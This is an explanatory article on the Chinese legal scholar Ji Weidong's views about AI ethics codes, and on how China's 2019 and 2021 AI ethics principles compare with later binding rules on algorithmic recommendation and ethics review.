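# Ji Weidong on AI ethics principles and their enforcement in China

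## Ji Weidong and China's AI ethics documents of 2019 and 2021

Ji Weidong (季卫东) is a legal sociologist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who writes and speaks about how law should govern artificial intelligence (AI). In 2019 and 2021, a national expert committee linked to China's science ministry published ethical principles for the people who build, manage and use AI. Neither text sets a penalty for ignoring it. Making such principles binding depends partly on legal institutions, which Ji had been writing about for some thirty years when the first text appeared.

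### Ji's career and writings

Ji earned a law degree at Peking University in 1983, then a master's degree in 1987 and a doctorate in 1993 at Kyoto University. Kobe University made him an associate professor in 1990 and a full professor in 1996, according to an older biography, Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东*. He stayed at Kobe until 2008, apart from a year as a visiting scholar at Stanford, then returned to China to serve as dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong's law school until 2018. According to his faculty profile, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Ji Weidong*, he now directs the university's Center for AI Governance and Law, presides over its China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies, and chairs the computational law association of the China Computer Federation.

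He also co-chairs the board of the Global AI Network, which the United Nations University, a UN research and teaching body, launched in 2024. The network does research and training and promotes evidence-based policymaking. United Nations University's *Global AI Network* (2026) reports that it has 131 members in 37 countries.

Several of Ji's recent Chinese books deal with law and digital technology. He edited *Legal Changes in the AI Era* (2020) and two 2024 volumes, *Computational Law and Data Ethics* and *Information and Legal Reasoning in AIoT* (AIoT is AI combined with networked devices). He wrote *The Order of the Metaverse* (2023), on virtual people and crypto assets. In English, Ji (2022) discussed AI networks and big data in a long book on the rule of law in China, published by Cambridge University Press.

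His best-known work is a 1993 essay, "The Significance of Legal Procedure", which has nothing to do with computers. The abstract of Ji's *Epilogue to the Enlarged Chinese Edition* says the essay is "widely regarded" as his most representative work, and that he put it first in his collected papers because of an intuition that procedural justice is the key to institutional innovation in China. Procedural justice is the fairness of the steps that lead to a decision, as distinct from the rightness of the result. The essay also opens the first volume of Ji's *Building the Rule of Law in China* (2017), which the publisher presents as the earliest Chinese work of a "new proceduralism". The tensions Ji examines there include those between substantive and procedural justice and between moral and legal debate.

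Ji's interest in how ethical norms take effect follows from his work on procedure and the sociology of law, which examines how people use rules in practice. In *The Sociology of Law in China* (1990), he observed that Chinese legal scholars had been confined to annotating and publicising laws and decrees, and argued that in a changing society the existing values and norms must themselves go through a "baptism of fire". *Space of Choice and Judicial Discretion in China* (2004) held that studying how judges relate to legal rules is enough to understand the basic features of a legal order. Ji has also long studied trial implementation, the Chinese practice of putting a law into force provisionally and revising it in the light of experience. A scholar with this background who reads that "AI should be fair" will want to know who decides whether a given system is fair, by what steps, and what someone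 who disagrees can do about it. Without those answers, the principle may still influence people, but nobody can hold a company to it.

A further reason concerns disagreement. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Perspective on the Three Elements of Law* (2022), Ji said in a September 2022 lecture that a legal system made up of plural elements especially needs communication, and that communication needs impartial procedures to set the rules for rational dialogue. On that view, procedure matters most where people do not already share the same values. The lecture was about law in general, and the report does not mention AI ethics codes.

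### Ethics codes, soft law and hard law

An AI ethics code is a published list of values or principles that its publisher asks people who build, manage or use AI to follow. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released one such code, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, in May 2019. The code's first principle for research and development is "Do Good".

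Soft law consists of norms issued to guide conduct that carry no legal penalty for breach. One example is the guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications that China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published on 19 May 2026. *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), from SESEC, a European standardisation office in China, describes the guideline as a "principle-based reference" for companies, regulators, testing institutions and industry associations.

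China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is hard law, meaning binding rules that a regulator or court can enforce. It is one of three data statutes that form the basis of the country's governance of data and AI, according to United Nations University's *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), an account of a talk by Ji.

Both of the Chinese documents below are ethics codes and also soft law, because "ethics code" describes a text's content and "soft" or "hard" describes its legal force. A sentence from either document would become hard law if a legislature copied it into a statute.

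### The 2019 Governance Principles

The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee issued the 2019 Governance Principles on 17 June 2019. The science ministry had set up the committee that March to research AI governance policy and look for areas of international cooperation, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The committee had its origins in the State Council's 2017 national AI plan. Its chair was Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Four of the other six members were academics, and the remaining two came from the retailer JD.com and the computer-vision company Megvii. The release note to the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) describes an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts and a round of consultation, and presents the principles as a framework and guide to action.

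Ji was not one of the seven members, and Yang's *Ethical A.I. in China* does not list him among those who attended the committee's first meeting on 26 March 2019. His profile mentions an advisory post with a similar name, but it is with a different body, the expert committee of Shanghai's AI pilot zone. His nearest link to the national committee is through the Shanghai Jiao Tong centre he directs, under which Yang lists a work on AI and international standards by Li Renhan, a committee member. This is not evidence that Ji took part in the drafting.

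The text runs to about two pages. In the English of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the eight principles come to this:

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI development should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and morality, and respect human rights.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should eliminate bias and discrimination at every stage from data collection to application, and protect the interests of everyone affected.
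3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should save resources, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups adapt, without data or platform monopolies.
4. Respect for privacy: individuals have a right to know and to choose, and need better ways to grant and revoke permission to use their data.
5. Security and controllability: systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually open to audit, supervision and tracing.
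6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and others should obey the law and ethical norms, under an accountability mechanism that makes clear who answers for what.
7. Open collaboration: disciplines, sectors and countries should work together towards an international framework that respects each country's own principles and practices.
8. Agile governance: those who govern AI should find and resolve risks while promoting innovation, and should keep studying the risks of more advanced AI in the future.

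Much of this was common ground in 2019. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) describes a comparison of more than twenty sets of AI principles in which keywords such as privacy, security, transparency, accountability and fairness recurred. The emphasis on control is more specific to China. In Yang's tally of themes, controllability shares first place with security and privacy in the Chinese documents but is not in the top three in those from the European Union or the United States. The tally covers only 22 Chinese documents, so it indicates a tendency at most.

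The official Chinese text and its English versions do not always match. In the Chinese text and DigiChina's translation, the fairness principle is that developers should eliminate bias and discrimination. In China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they should do so "as much as possible". That difference could decide a case under a statute, but it has no legal effect here because the committee provided no way to bring a case.

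Huang Tiejun of Peking University, a member of the committee, thought the principles needed more mechanisms to put them into practice. He is the second author of the survey by Wu and colleagues, who argue that engineers should translate ethical principles into software specifications and check AI systems against them throughout development and operation. Their remedy is mostly technical. Engineers could use it to check whether a model meets a chosen measure of fairness, but Wu and colleagues concede that researchers disagree about which measure is right and that some measures are incompatible. The 2019 Governance Principles do not specify who should choose the measure.

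### The 2021 Ethical Norms

On 25 September 2021 the same committee issued a longer text to refine and implement the first. The Ministry of Science and Technology's announcement, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), reproduces all 25 articles but does not list the individual drafters.

Article 3 sets out the six basic requirements for every kind of AI activity. The first two, to enhance human well-being and to promote fairness and justice, largely restate 2019, though the committee added that providers should offer vulnerable groups an alternative to the AI service where they need one. The third is to protect privacy and security. The fourth, controllability and trustworthiness, goes well beyond the 2019 version. In 2019, engineers were expected to gradually improve controllability. By 2021, the committee said people should be able to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI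 or suspend an AI system's operation at any time. The fifth, accountability, is based on the statement that humans bear ultimate responsibility. Under the sixth, ethical literacy, people should learn about AI ethics and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

The committee's other large change was to sort duties by activity. The 2019 text addresses all "parties related to AI development" together. The 2021 Ethical Norms divide these parties into four groups and distribute the 18 specific requirements among the groups, with one requirement per article.

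| Activity | What it covers | Some of the specific requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Management (Articles 5–9) | Planning, making and carrying out policy, regulations and technical standards, allocating resources, supervision | Define the limits of official power and do not use it to infringe legal rights; monitor risks and set up early warning |
| Research and development (Articles 10–13) | Scientific research, technology development, product development | Review one's own work; improve data quality; strengthen ethics review when collecting data and developing algorithms |
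| Supply (Articles 14–17) | Production, operation and sale of AI products and services | Tell users that a product uses AI; give them a simple way to leave the AI mode; prepare emergency plans and compensation for losses |
| Use (Articles 18–22) | Purchase, consumption and operation | Assess a product before using it; respect other people's right not to use AI; report security flaws and gaps in the law |

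The management articles are the most unexpected part, since "management" here includes writing regulations and supervising others. In Article 7, the committee asks officials to respect the privacy, freedom and dignity of the people their decisions affect. The supply articles come closest to ordinary consumer protection. A company could check its compliance with them without much interpretation, for example by confirming that it tells users they are dealing with AI. Other articles are as general as anything in the earlier text. In Article 18, for instance, the committee asks users to consider fully the legitimate interests of everyone concerned.

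In Article 12 of the 2021 document, the committee also added "verifiable" and "predictable" to the 2019 list of qualities that AI should gradually acquire, such as being auditable and traceable. The 2019 call to study the risks of more advanced future AI has no direct counterpart in 2021, when the committee wrote only of potential risks in AI's development.

The committee did not add a means of enforcement. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with a note that the document neither specifies how the norms are to be enforced nor mentions punishments for violating them. The closing articles confirm this. Article 23 makes the committee itself responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their implementation. Article 24 allows government departments, companies, universities and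 associations to write more specific norms, but does not require them to.

Some of the wording sounds stricter than that. Article 20 "strictly" forbids harm to national security and public safety, and Article 15 bars suppliers from selling products that fall short of quality standards. But any penalty for breaking these prohibitions would have to come from other legislation. For example, a company that steals personal data breaks the norm on privacy, but it would be punished under China's data protection statutes.

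The *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) have been in force as soft law since September 2021. Under Article 25, they took effect on the day of publication. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, labels them as proposed and not yet enacted, which is wrong if it means that they were still a draft.

The committee called for an accountability mechanism in the sixth principle of 2019 and again in Article 3 of the 2021 Ethical Norms, but neither passage names a body to run it, a way to complain or a deadline. Article 13 of the Norms asks developers to strengthen ethics review, the examination of a project by a committee against set ethical criteria, but doesn't name a reviewer. The government has since issued separate interim measures on ethics review, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates.

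## Ji on ethics codes and enforceable law

Ji's most direct statement on the limits of AI ethics codes comes from a 2026 keynote at Tech Week Shanghai. According to United Nations University's 26 May blog post about the speech, Ji argued that governance debates "cannot rely solely on abstract discussions" of AI ethics or of universal value alignment. Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human moral values. The post never quotes Ji directly, so the wording is the university's. If "solely" reflects what Ji said, the claim was only that ethics codes are insufficient, which is no reason to drop them.

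### The argument, premise by premise

Ji's reasons come from a speech, a lecture and an article, each on a different subject. In order, they run:

1. AI is changing faster than the institutions that govern it (speech, 2026).
2. Societies differ in their moral values, so a single list of principles will not settle what to do (speech, 2026).
3. A value can guide a decision only once people have worked out how it applies and how much it counts against other values (article, about 2019).
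4. People who disagree need impartial procedures for dealing with their disagreement (lecture, 2022).
5. Governments have to define minimum requirements that they can enforce (speech, 2026).

On these premises, an ethics code has little hold on anyone until officials and engineers turn it into legal duties, technical requirements and audits.

The university supports the premise about speed with figures from Stanford's AI Index. Companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, and AI-related safety incidents rose by more than 55% that year. These figures suggest growing pressure on regulators, though incident counts also rise when more people use AI and report problems. But speed alone is a poor argument for hard law, because a legislature usually takes longer to amend a statute than a committee takes to revise a code. *中国人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"), a June 2026 essay in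 the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, also warns that a law built around a list of risks may not fit how AI's abilities develop. According to the university, Ji expects a long adjustment and noted that the legal and corporate systems that followed the Industrial Revolution took decades to stabilise.

Ji's premise about moral disagreement is also why he doubts that the world can agree on one ethics for AI. Even within one country, a principle such as fairness leaves much open to interpretation. Ji's older article *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argument in the Age of AI", about 2019) is more helpful on this point than the speech. In it, he examined software that assists judges. He wrote that such software can help courts decide like cases alike, but can also reduce legal argument to a formality and encourage algorithmic discrimination. He therefore wanted legal experts to intervene in machine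 learning and supervise it, and designers to leave room for interpretation and argument.

Ji also proposed a way to make values usable by a computer. Lawyers would begin with general clauses, which are broadly worded provisions that judges apply case by case, and meta-rules, which govern how to use other rules. They would use these to build a catalogue of recognised points of argument and a system of value standards, and then establish value functions and weights. In ordinary usage, a value function scores how well an outcome serves a value, and a weight sets how much that score counts.

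The committee endorsed both fairness and privacy in the 2019 Governance Principles without ranking them, so somebody has to decide how to weigh them when they conflict. For example, a lender that wants to check whether its credit model discriminates against an ethnic minority may need to record applicants' ethnicity, which the privacy principle gives it a reason not to collect. Published weights would at least give the lender an answer and give an applicant something to challenge. Choosing the weights would still be a moral choice, and Ji's emphasis on impartial procedure matters most there. He also wanted developers to include the concrete setting of a dispute in the model, which is hard to reconcile with weights fixed in advance. His article is about courts, so applying it to ethics codes is an inference.

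Under the last premise, governments are responsible for setting enforceable minimum requirements, but this does not commit Ji to regulating everything by statute. The university's post compares three approaches and treats none as sufficient alone. The European Union relies on hard law, which has set influential standards for data protection but raises costs and can make smaller firms less agile. The United States prefers soft law and voluntary compliance, which have helped companies develop AI quickly but have also produced fragmented rules and given large technology firms considerable influence over policy. China combines statutes with more flexible tools such as algorithm filing and data exchanges. The contrast is rough, since the American measures in the post include the CLOUD Act, a binding federal statute on access to data.

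A principle can also be made enforceable without a new law, as Simon Chesterman argues in *从伦理到法律* ("From Ethics to Law", 2025), an article published in Chinese in Caixin's journal *比较*. He agrees with Ji that general principles cannot settle every case, and illustrates this with an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot freezes because two of its built-in laws conflict. But Chesterman thinks people often exaggerate the need for new rules on AI, and he favours asking, field by field, whether existing law is adequate. He still wants some new rules that apply generally, mainly to secure human control and transparency. Ji's premise still holds if "enforceable" includes duties under existing laws, one of which the lender in the example might already be breaking.

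### Ji on the 2019 and 2021 documents

A search found no comments by Ji on the 2019 Governance Principles or the 2021 Ethical Norms. He may have discussed them in his many Chinese writings and talks, but his general argument does not assess either document. The university's post describes China's approach without mentioning them, and its international comparison is between legal systems, not ethics codes.

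In mid-2021, a few months before the committee issued the Norms, MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* assessed how far China had put its principles into practice. It described progress on ethics issues in particular sectors, but found a large gap between defining broad principles and implementing them through standards, laws and government or corporate regulation. This supports the general diagnosis for the period when China had the 2019 text and few AI-specific rules. However, the evidence is over five years old, and China has regulated a good deal since then.

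### The three-part framework of 2026

In the same speech, Ji proposed dividing the work between governments, companies and international organisations. The university calls this a "tripartite governance framework" and presents it as an alternative to reactive data localisation, in which states respond to risks by keeping data within their borders.

Governments would set the legal minimum. For data, they would set safety thresholds for transfers abroad, classify critical data and keep negative lists, which name what is restricted and leave the rest open. For AI systems, they would enforce algorithmic accountability and set up real-time oversight. They would also work with companies on test environments, auditing systems and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new technology under supervision and adjusted rules.

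Companies would build these requirements into technical design, internal audits, compliance procedures and safety work. A rule about data might become a check that software runs before releasing a file. According to the university, Ji stressed the value of internationally recognised technical standards for this work, specifically those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency.

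International organisations would make the national systems compatible. They would harmonise standards, reduce differences in enforcement, help countries certify products across borders and improve digital literacy. Universities would train people to understand both the technology and the law.

In a hypothetical case, a Shanghai company trains a diagnostic model on hospital scans and wants to sell it in Singapore. Chinese regulators would decide whether the scans count as critical data and how much the company may send abroad. The company would program that limit into its systems and keep records for auditors. An international certification scheme would let the authorities in Singapore rely on the audit without repeating it.

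The post includes no penalty for a company that fails its audit and no way for a patient to complain if the model misdiagnoses them. The committee left the same gaps in 2019 and 2021. An outline of global governance can reasonably leave such details to legislators, but the lack of a complaint process stands out in a proposal by a scholar of procedure.

Ji's framework gives ordinary users no role of their own. *人工智能的四个“时代之问”，中国如何作答* (2026), a newspaper article by an associate professor of law at Tongji University, describes four participants in China's approach to AI. The government guides and supervises, companies regulate themselves and bear the main responsibility, industry bodies write standards and ethical guidance, and the public monitors and gives feedback. The article favourably describes official policy, while Ji proposes a framework for the whole world, so the two are not direct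 rivals. But the arrangement it describes includes people outside government and industry who might notice that a company is ignoring a rule.

Ji's framework also depends on soft law more than its emphasis on enforceable baselines suggests. ISO standards and NIST's AI guidelines are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. This part of the framework would fail if companies had no reason to follow voluntary norms.

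### Shen Kui on how soft law takes effect

In *论软法的实施机制* ("On the Implementation Mechanisms of Soft Law", 2024), Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, examined why people do or do not follow voluntary norms. Shen used AI ethics codes as the main example and named both Chinese documents. The article does not cite Ji, but it is relevant to several of his premises.

Shen distinguishes between the validity of soft law, which is whether people have good reason to follow it, and its effectiveness, which is whether they do. Shen argues that AI ethics codes suffer from an "effectiveness deficit", meaning that organisations have invested heavily in writing them and got little compliance in return. Part of the evidence comes from the non-profit group AlgorithmWatch, whose inventory of guidelines includes the 2019 Governance Principles. By 2020 the group had collected more than 160 guidelines,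 only ten of which had an enforcement mechanism.

Shen also cites an experiment from North Carolina State University. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They told some participants to use the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and did not show it to the others. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that handing someone a code does little by itself. It is weaker evidence about codes that a company builds into its working routines, because the experiment tested answers to written questions rather than conduct over months of work.

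Three of Shen's seven reasons for the deficit concern the codes themselves. The codes are not compulsory, their language is abstract, and so many of them overlap that companies struggle to follow them all. Shen summarises a comparison by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of 84 documents, which identified eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document, and the documents differed on what each one meant and how to implement it.

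The other reasons concern the world in which people apply the codes:

- Companies stand to gain so much from AI that ethical concerns rarely outweigh the money.
- Compliance can be paradoxical, since engineers may develop privacy-protecting techniques with data that companies gathered by invading privacy.
- Business, industry and science each follow their own goals, which limits what outside ethical criticism can change.
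- Governments and companies treat the advance of AI as inevitable, and so try to adapt to it instead of restraining it.

Shen borrows an image from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane.

Shen agrees with Ji that codes are weak but blames moral disagreement much less. Shen takes the widespread worry about AI as a sign that ethical consensus is common, but thinks economic interest defeats it. The 84-document comparison gives Ji some support, because people can agree on the word "fairness" and still mean different things by it. But if Shen is right about economic interest, codes would fail even in a society that agreed on every value. Ji's case for enforceable rules would then be stronger than his own premise about values makes it, because a fine changes a company's calculations whether or not its managers share the legislator's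 morals.

The premise about speed supports Ji's argument less well. Shen lists five advantages that soft law keeps, and the first is that it is quick to write and revise. Shen traces the worry about slow law to a 1986 observation by the US Office of Technology Assessment that technology was changing faster than the legal structures governing it. Ji starts from much the same observation, which, taken alone, favours codes over statutes. Ji's best answer is the sandboxes and auditing systems that governments would adapt as the technology changes, though these require regulators with enough expertise to keep up.

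Soft law has other advantages. Separate codes can suit very different technologies, and companies and governments can experiment with them together. Once enough people accept soft law, it also puts pressure on those who ignore it. It can cross borders too, which helps the international part of Ji's framework. Shen accepts that EU law influences other countries, but points out that it does not bind firms with no interest in the European market.

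Shen then describes six indirect mechanisms that can make a code effective without giving it legal force of its own.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example in Shen's article |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | A group keeps a code up to date, promotes it or watches whether people follow it | AlgorithmWatch, the AI Now Institute |
| Pressure | Media, employees or independent monitors make a breach costly | Google dissolved a new AI ethics board in 2019 after thousands of employees protested |
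| Incentives | Companies that comply gain certificates, sales, funding or lighter supervision | Government buyers could require ethical compliance |
| Technical methods | Engineers consider ethics at each stage of development | ECCOLA, a modular method that a researcher at Finland's University of Vaasa helped develop |
| Specific benchmarks | Specialists adapt a general principle to one use | Robots that help with bathing or walking raise different concerns |
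| Interaction with hard law | Legislators adopt a code's content, or officials rely on it when they apply a law | US regulators can treat a broken ethical promise as deceptive |

The technical methods and benchmarks fit Ji's view of the company's role almost exactly. One of Shen's examples is a standard datasheet that Timnit Gebru's research team designed to record a training dataset's origin, contents and intended use. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying out these datasheets internally. An engineer can fill in a datasheet far more easily than comply with an instruction to be fair, and introducing datasheets did not require a statute.

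Pressure is less dependable. Shen says public criticism works only where the media are open and consumers care about ethics and can choose a compliant product instead. Staff protests also need institutions that allow them. Shen's examples of protest all come from the United States, so it is uncertain whether similar protests would influence a Chinese company. One of them is hardly soft law, because the 11,500 Hollywood writers who went on strike for 148 days in 2023 won limits on the use of AI through a collective agreement with the studios.

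Rewarding companies for good internal systems with lighter supervision also carries a risk. Shen doubts that internal ethics teams are always independent, and cites Google's dismissal of Gebru in 2020 after she wrote a paper criticising large language models. A regulator that relaxed its checks because a company had such a team could miss problems there just when the team lost its influence. Ji's combination of internal audits and government oversight is safer, provided that officials examine the audits themselves.

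The way ethics codes interact with hard law bears most directly on Ji's last premise. In the United States, a company may publish an ethics code voluntarily, but if it breaks its public promises, the Federal Trade Commission can act against it for unfair or deceptive business practices. The penalty comes from a general law against misleading the public, which legislators wrote without AI in mind. In 2018, California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 in a resolution that places no duties on companies. This makes Shen's other example, that California has written the principles into state legislation, weaker than it sounds.

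Ji is right that some rules must be enforceable, but a government doesn't have to turn each ethical principle into its own statute. Wang Shao of Tongji University, in *人工智能伦理治理与人工智能法治的对齐* ("Aligning AI Ethics Governance with the AI Rule of Law"), argues that ethics cannot achieve value alignment alone, but that authorities also face practical obstacles in enforcing and applying the law. Wang proposes combining the two, with designers building in some tolerance for error, supervisors applying both ethical and legal standards, and liability being proportionate.

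## From ethics norms to legal duties in China

An ethical norm needs five things to become a legal duty. Someone specific must owe the duty, and there must be a way to tell whether they have met it. Someone must be able to obtain evidence, an authority must have the power to act on it, and there must be a remedy, such as a fine, an order to stop or compensation. This list summarises how legal duties usually work and does not come from Ji.

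### The right to refuse or leave an AI service

Suppose a woman wants a video app to stop choosing clips for her, and relies on the right in the 2021 Ethical Norms to refuse, leave or suspend an AI service. Article 16 makes suppliers responsible for giving users a way to quit the AI mode. In the English version on AGORA, this should be "simple and easy-to-understand", which leaves it unclear whether an exit buried four menus deep would qualify. The Norms don't require the company to record her request or any authority to investigate it, and they give her no remedy if the company ignores her.

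She is better off under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The internet regulator issued these rules jointly with three other departments, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover all five points:

- The provider of the recommendation service owes the duty.
- Under Article 17, the provider must offer either an option that does not target her personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. If she switches them off, the provider must stop immediately.
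- Under Article 28, the provider must keep network records and give inspectors technical and data support.
- The internet, telecommunications, police and market regulators supervise providers, and under Article 30 anyone may complain to them.
- Under Article 31, the regulators can issue a warning and order the provider to fix the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

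The maximum fine is about $14,000, which is trivial for a large platform. A suspension of updates would hurt a video app much more. The woman receives no money under Article 31, but Article 22 requires the app to give her a convenient way to complain and to tell her how long a reply will take.

The regulators made only part of the 2021 norm binding. Because Article 17 gives providers a choice, the app can comply by offering a feed that ignores her profile, even though an algorithm still ranks the clips. The rules also don't let her suspend the system itself. *算法推荐终于可关闭* ("Algorithmic Recommendation Can Finally Be Switched Off"), a Chinese commentary that the think tank CSIS translated, called the off switch a global precedent but discussed the difficulties of implementing it.

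The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in force since 1 November 2021, applies to automated decisions that use personal information. Companies that push content or advertising through such decisions must offer an untargeted option or an easy way to refuse. When a decision has a major effect on someone, such as a bank rejecting a loan application, that person can demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made by automated means alone. The duty falls on whoever determines why and how to process the data. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, and individuals can sue if a company rejects their requests. A company that has caused damage must prove that it was not at fault.

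Even together, these rules are narrower than the norm. If a clinic replaces its receptionist with a voice system, the committee's 2021 Ethical Norms support a patient who would rather speak to a person. But neither binding text clearly covers the case, because the system is not recommending content or making a major decision about the patient.

Drafters can also drop a norm when they write hard law. According to DigiChina's notes on the 2022 rules, the regulators removed the earlier draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". In Article 8, by contrast, they adopted an ethical standard almost unchanged. Providers may not use algorithmic models that violate "ethics and morals", for example by leading users into addiction or excessive spending, and the fines in Article 31 apply. This duty is enforceable, but apart from the two examples, what counts as a breach is as vague as it would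 be in an ethics code.

### Ethics review from 2023 to 2026

Fairness and controllability are much harder to check from outside than an off switch, and for these the Chinese authorities have relied on ethics review. Article 7 of the 2022 rules already required providers of recommendation services to set up a technology ethics review system, and failure to do so is punishable under Article 31.

The Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) followed, and they apply to many fields of research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) was a draft specifically for AI, and the final measures came out the following spring. The Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reproduces the Chinese text of the final measures, and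 Geopolitechs provides an unofficial English translation.

| | 2023 measures | August 2025 draft | 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Adopted 7 September, published 8 October, in force 1 December 2023 | Published for comment 7 August 2025 | Issued and in force 20 March 2026, announced 3 April |
| Issuing bodies | Science ministry and nine others | Industry ministry and ten others | Industry ministry and nine others |
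| Who must set up a committee | Organisations in fields such as AI and medicine whose research touches ethically sensitive areas | Organisations working on AI that have the means | Same as in 2023 |
| Review criteria for AI | Fairness, transparency, reliability, controllability, data security, users' rights | Fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility, and a group covering staff qualifications, social value and risk | Human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility, privacy |
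| Outside expert review | Seven types of project, three of them in AI | The same three AI types | The same three AI types |
| Penalties | Under other laws, with civil and criminal liability where applicable | Under the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and other laws | Under that law, the three main data and security statutes and other laws |

Three types of AI project need outside expert review: systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can sway or mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for situations that put safety or health at risk.

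Suppose a Shanghai company is developing software that sets insulin doses for hospital patients without waiting for a doctor. Under the 2026 measures, supplemented by those of 2023, the review would go as follows:

1. The project leader submits a plan describing the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users, along with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written commitment to follow ethical requirements.
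2. At least five members of the company's ethics committee meet, including experts in AI, ethics and law. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes and another review, or reject it.
3. If they approve it, the company applies to the Shanghai authorities for outside review, because the software is highly autonomous and affects health. A panel of experts, none of them from the company's committee, checks whether the first decision was lawful and reasonable, and replies within 30 days.
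4. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion. It then reviews the project again, generally at least every six months, and can suspend or end it.

The possible outcomes in step 2 follow the Chinese text. Geopolitechs translates the middle one as "approval after modification", which wrongly suggests that the company could make the changes and start work without returning to the committee.

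Under the draft, an organisation could have avoided setting up a committee by arguing that it lacked the means. Among other changes, the ministries referred back to the 2023 rule in the final text, so the duty now depends on how sensitive the research is. Under Article 12, an organisation without a committee can send its project to an outside service centre, so Geopolitechs' commentary overstates the duty when it says that every organisation developing AI must have one. A question-and-answer piece in China Electronics News presents support for smaller companies as a way to lower their compliance costs.

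The final text also makes privacy a separate review criterion and moves human well-being from the end of the list to the top. It bars a service centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert review of the same project. The draft had no such rule. The final text is weaker in one respect, because it mentions only risks from the expected application of a technology, whereas the draft also required applicants to assess risks from its "misuse, and abuse". However, it adds a requirement that applicants describe how they will monitor risks.

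Ethics review now has a legally responsible party, written evidence and supervising authorities. An inspector can easily establish one kind of breach, running a project without approval, but the review criteria are less definite. The committee has to decide whether the standards for selecting training data are "reasonable" and whether users can control and intervene in the system's basic operation. The second question covers part of the 2021 norm on human control, but the company appoints and funds the committee that first answers it. The 2023 measures reduce this dependence by requiring at least one committee member from outside the organisation and rules on conflicts of interest.

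The measures are weakest on remedies. They set no fines of their own, probably because Chinese ministries can create fines in formal departmental rules, such as those of 2022, but not in ordinary policy documents. If the insulin company skipped the review but handled patients' data lawfully, the data statutes might not apply, and the authorities would have to rely on another law. Running a project without approval, exceeding the approved scope and forging documents are at least clear violations of the 2023 measures. Applicants, but not patients, can appeal a decision within three working days, though the 2023 measures let anyone report a violation.

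Article 26 of the 2026 measures may leave a gap in outside review. A project can skip the expert panel if it already goes through registration, filing or approval under rules that include ethical requirements. This avoids duplication, but it could exempt many of the systems that influence public opinion, because they must file under the 2022 rules. The officials who handle the filings would then determine how much scrutiny these systems receive.

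The government is still working out how to run the system. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a trial in provincial-level regions with national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as reasons for the trial.

### Ji's comparison of China with the EU and the US

In its account of Ji's 2026 keynote, United Nations University contrasts European hard law and American soft law with China's mix of statutes and flexible tools. The statutes are the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, the Data Security Law of 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law. The flexible tools include algorithm filing, data exchanges and the "Data 20 Rules", a set of policy measures on data. The aim is to guarantee a minimum of safety while letting companies trade data under supervision.

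China's practice largely fits this description. The regulators cited the same three statutes as the legal basis for the 2022 rules, and the ministries added all three to the penalty article of the 2026 measures. But algorithm filing is less flexible than the comparison suggests. Under Article 24 of the 2022 rules, a provider whose service can influence or mobilise public opinion must file within ten working days of starting it, and must include an assessment of its own algorithm. A provider that fails to file can face the same fines as one that offers no off switch. Filing is flexible in that the service can already be running, and under Article 25 the regulator must accept the filing if the materials are complete.

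The comparison is also mainly about data and online platforms. Its European examples are the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but not the AI Act of 2024. It does not mention China's ethics review measures, and Ji is not known to have commented on them.

### A general AI law and Sun Xiaoxia's objection to risk lists

China had no general AI law as of November 2026. On 6 November the standing committee of the national legislature adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. None of the laws listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was an AI statute. Legislators have addressed AI in narrower bills. A draft revision of the road traffic law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's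 *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

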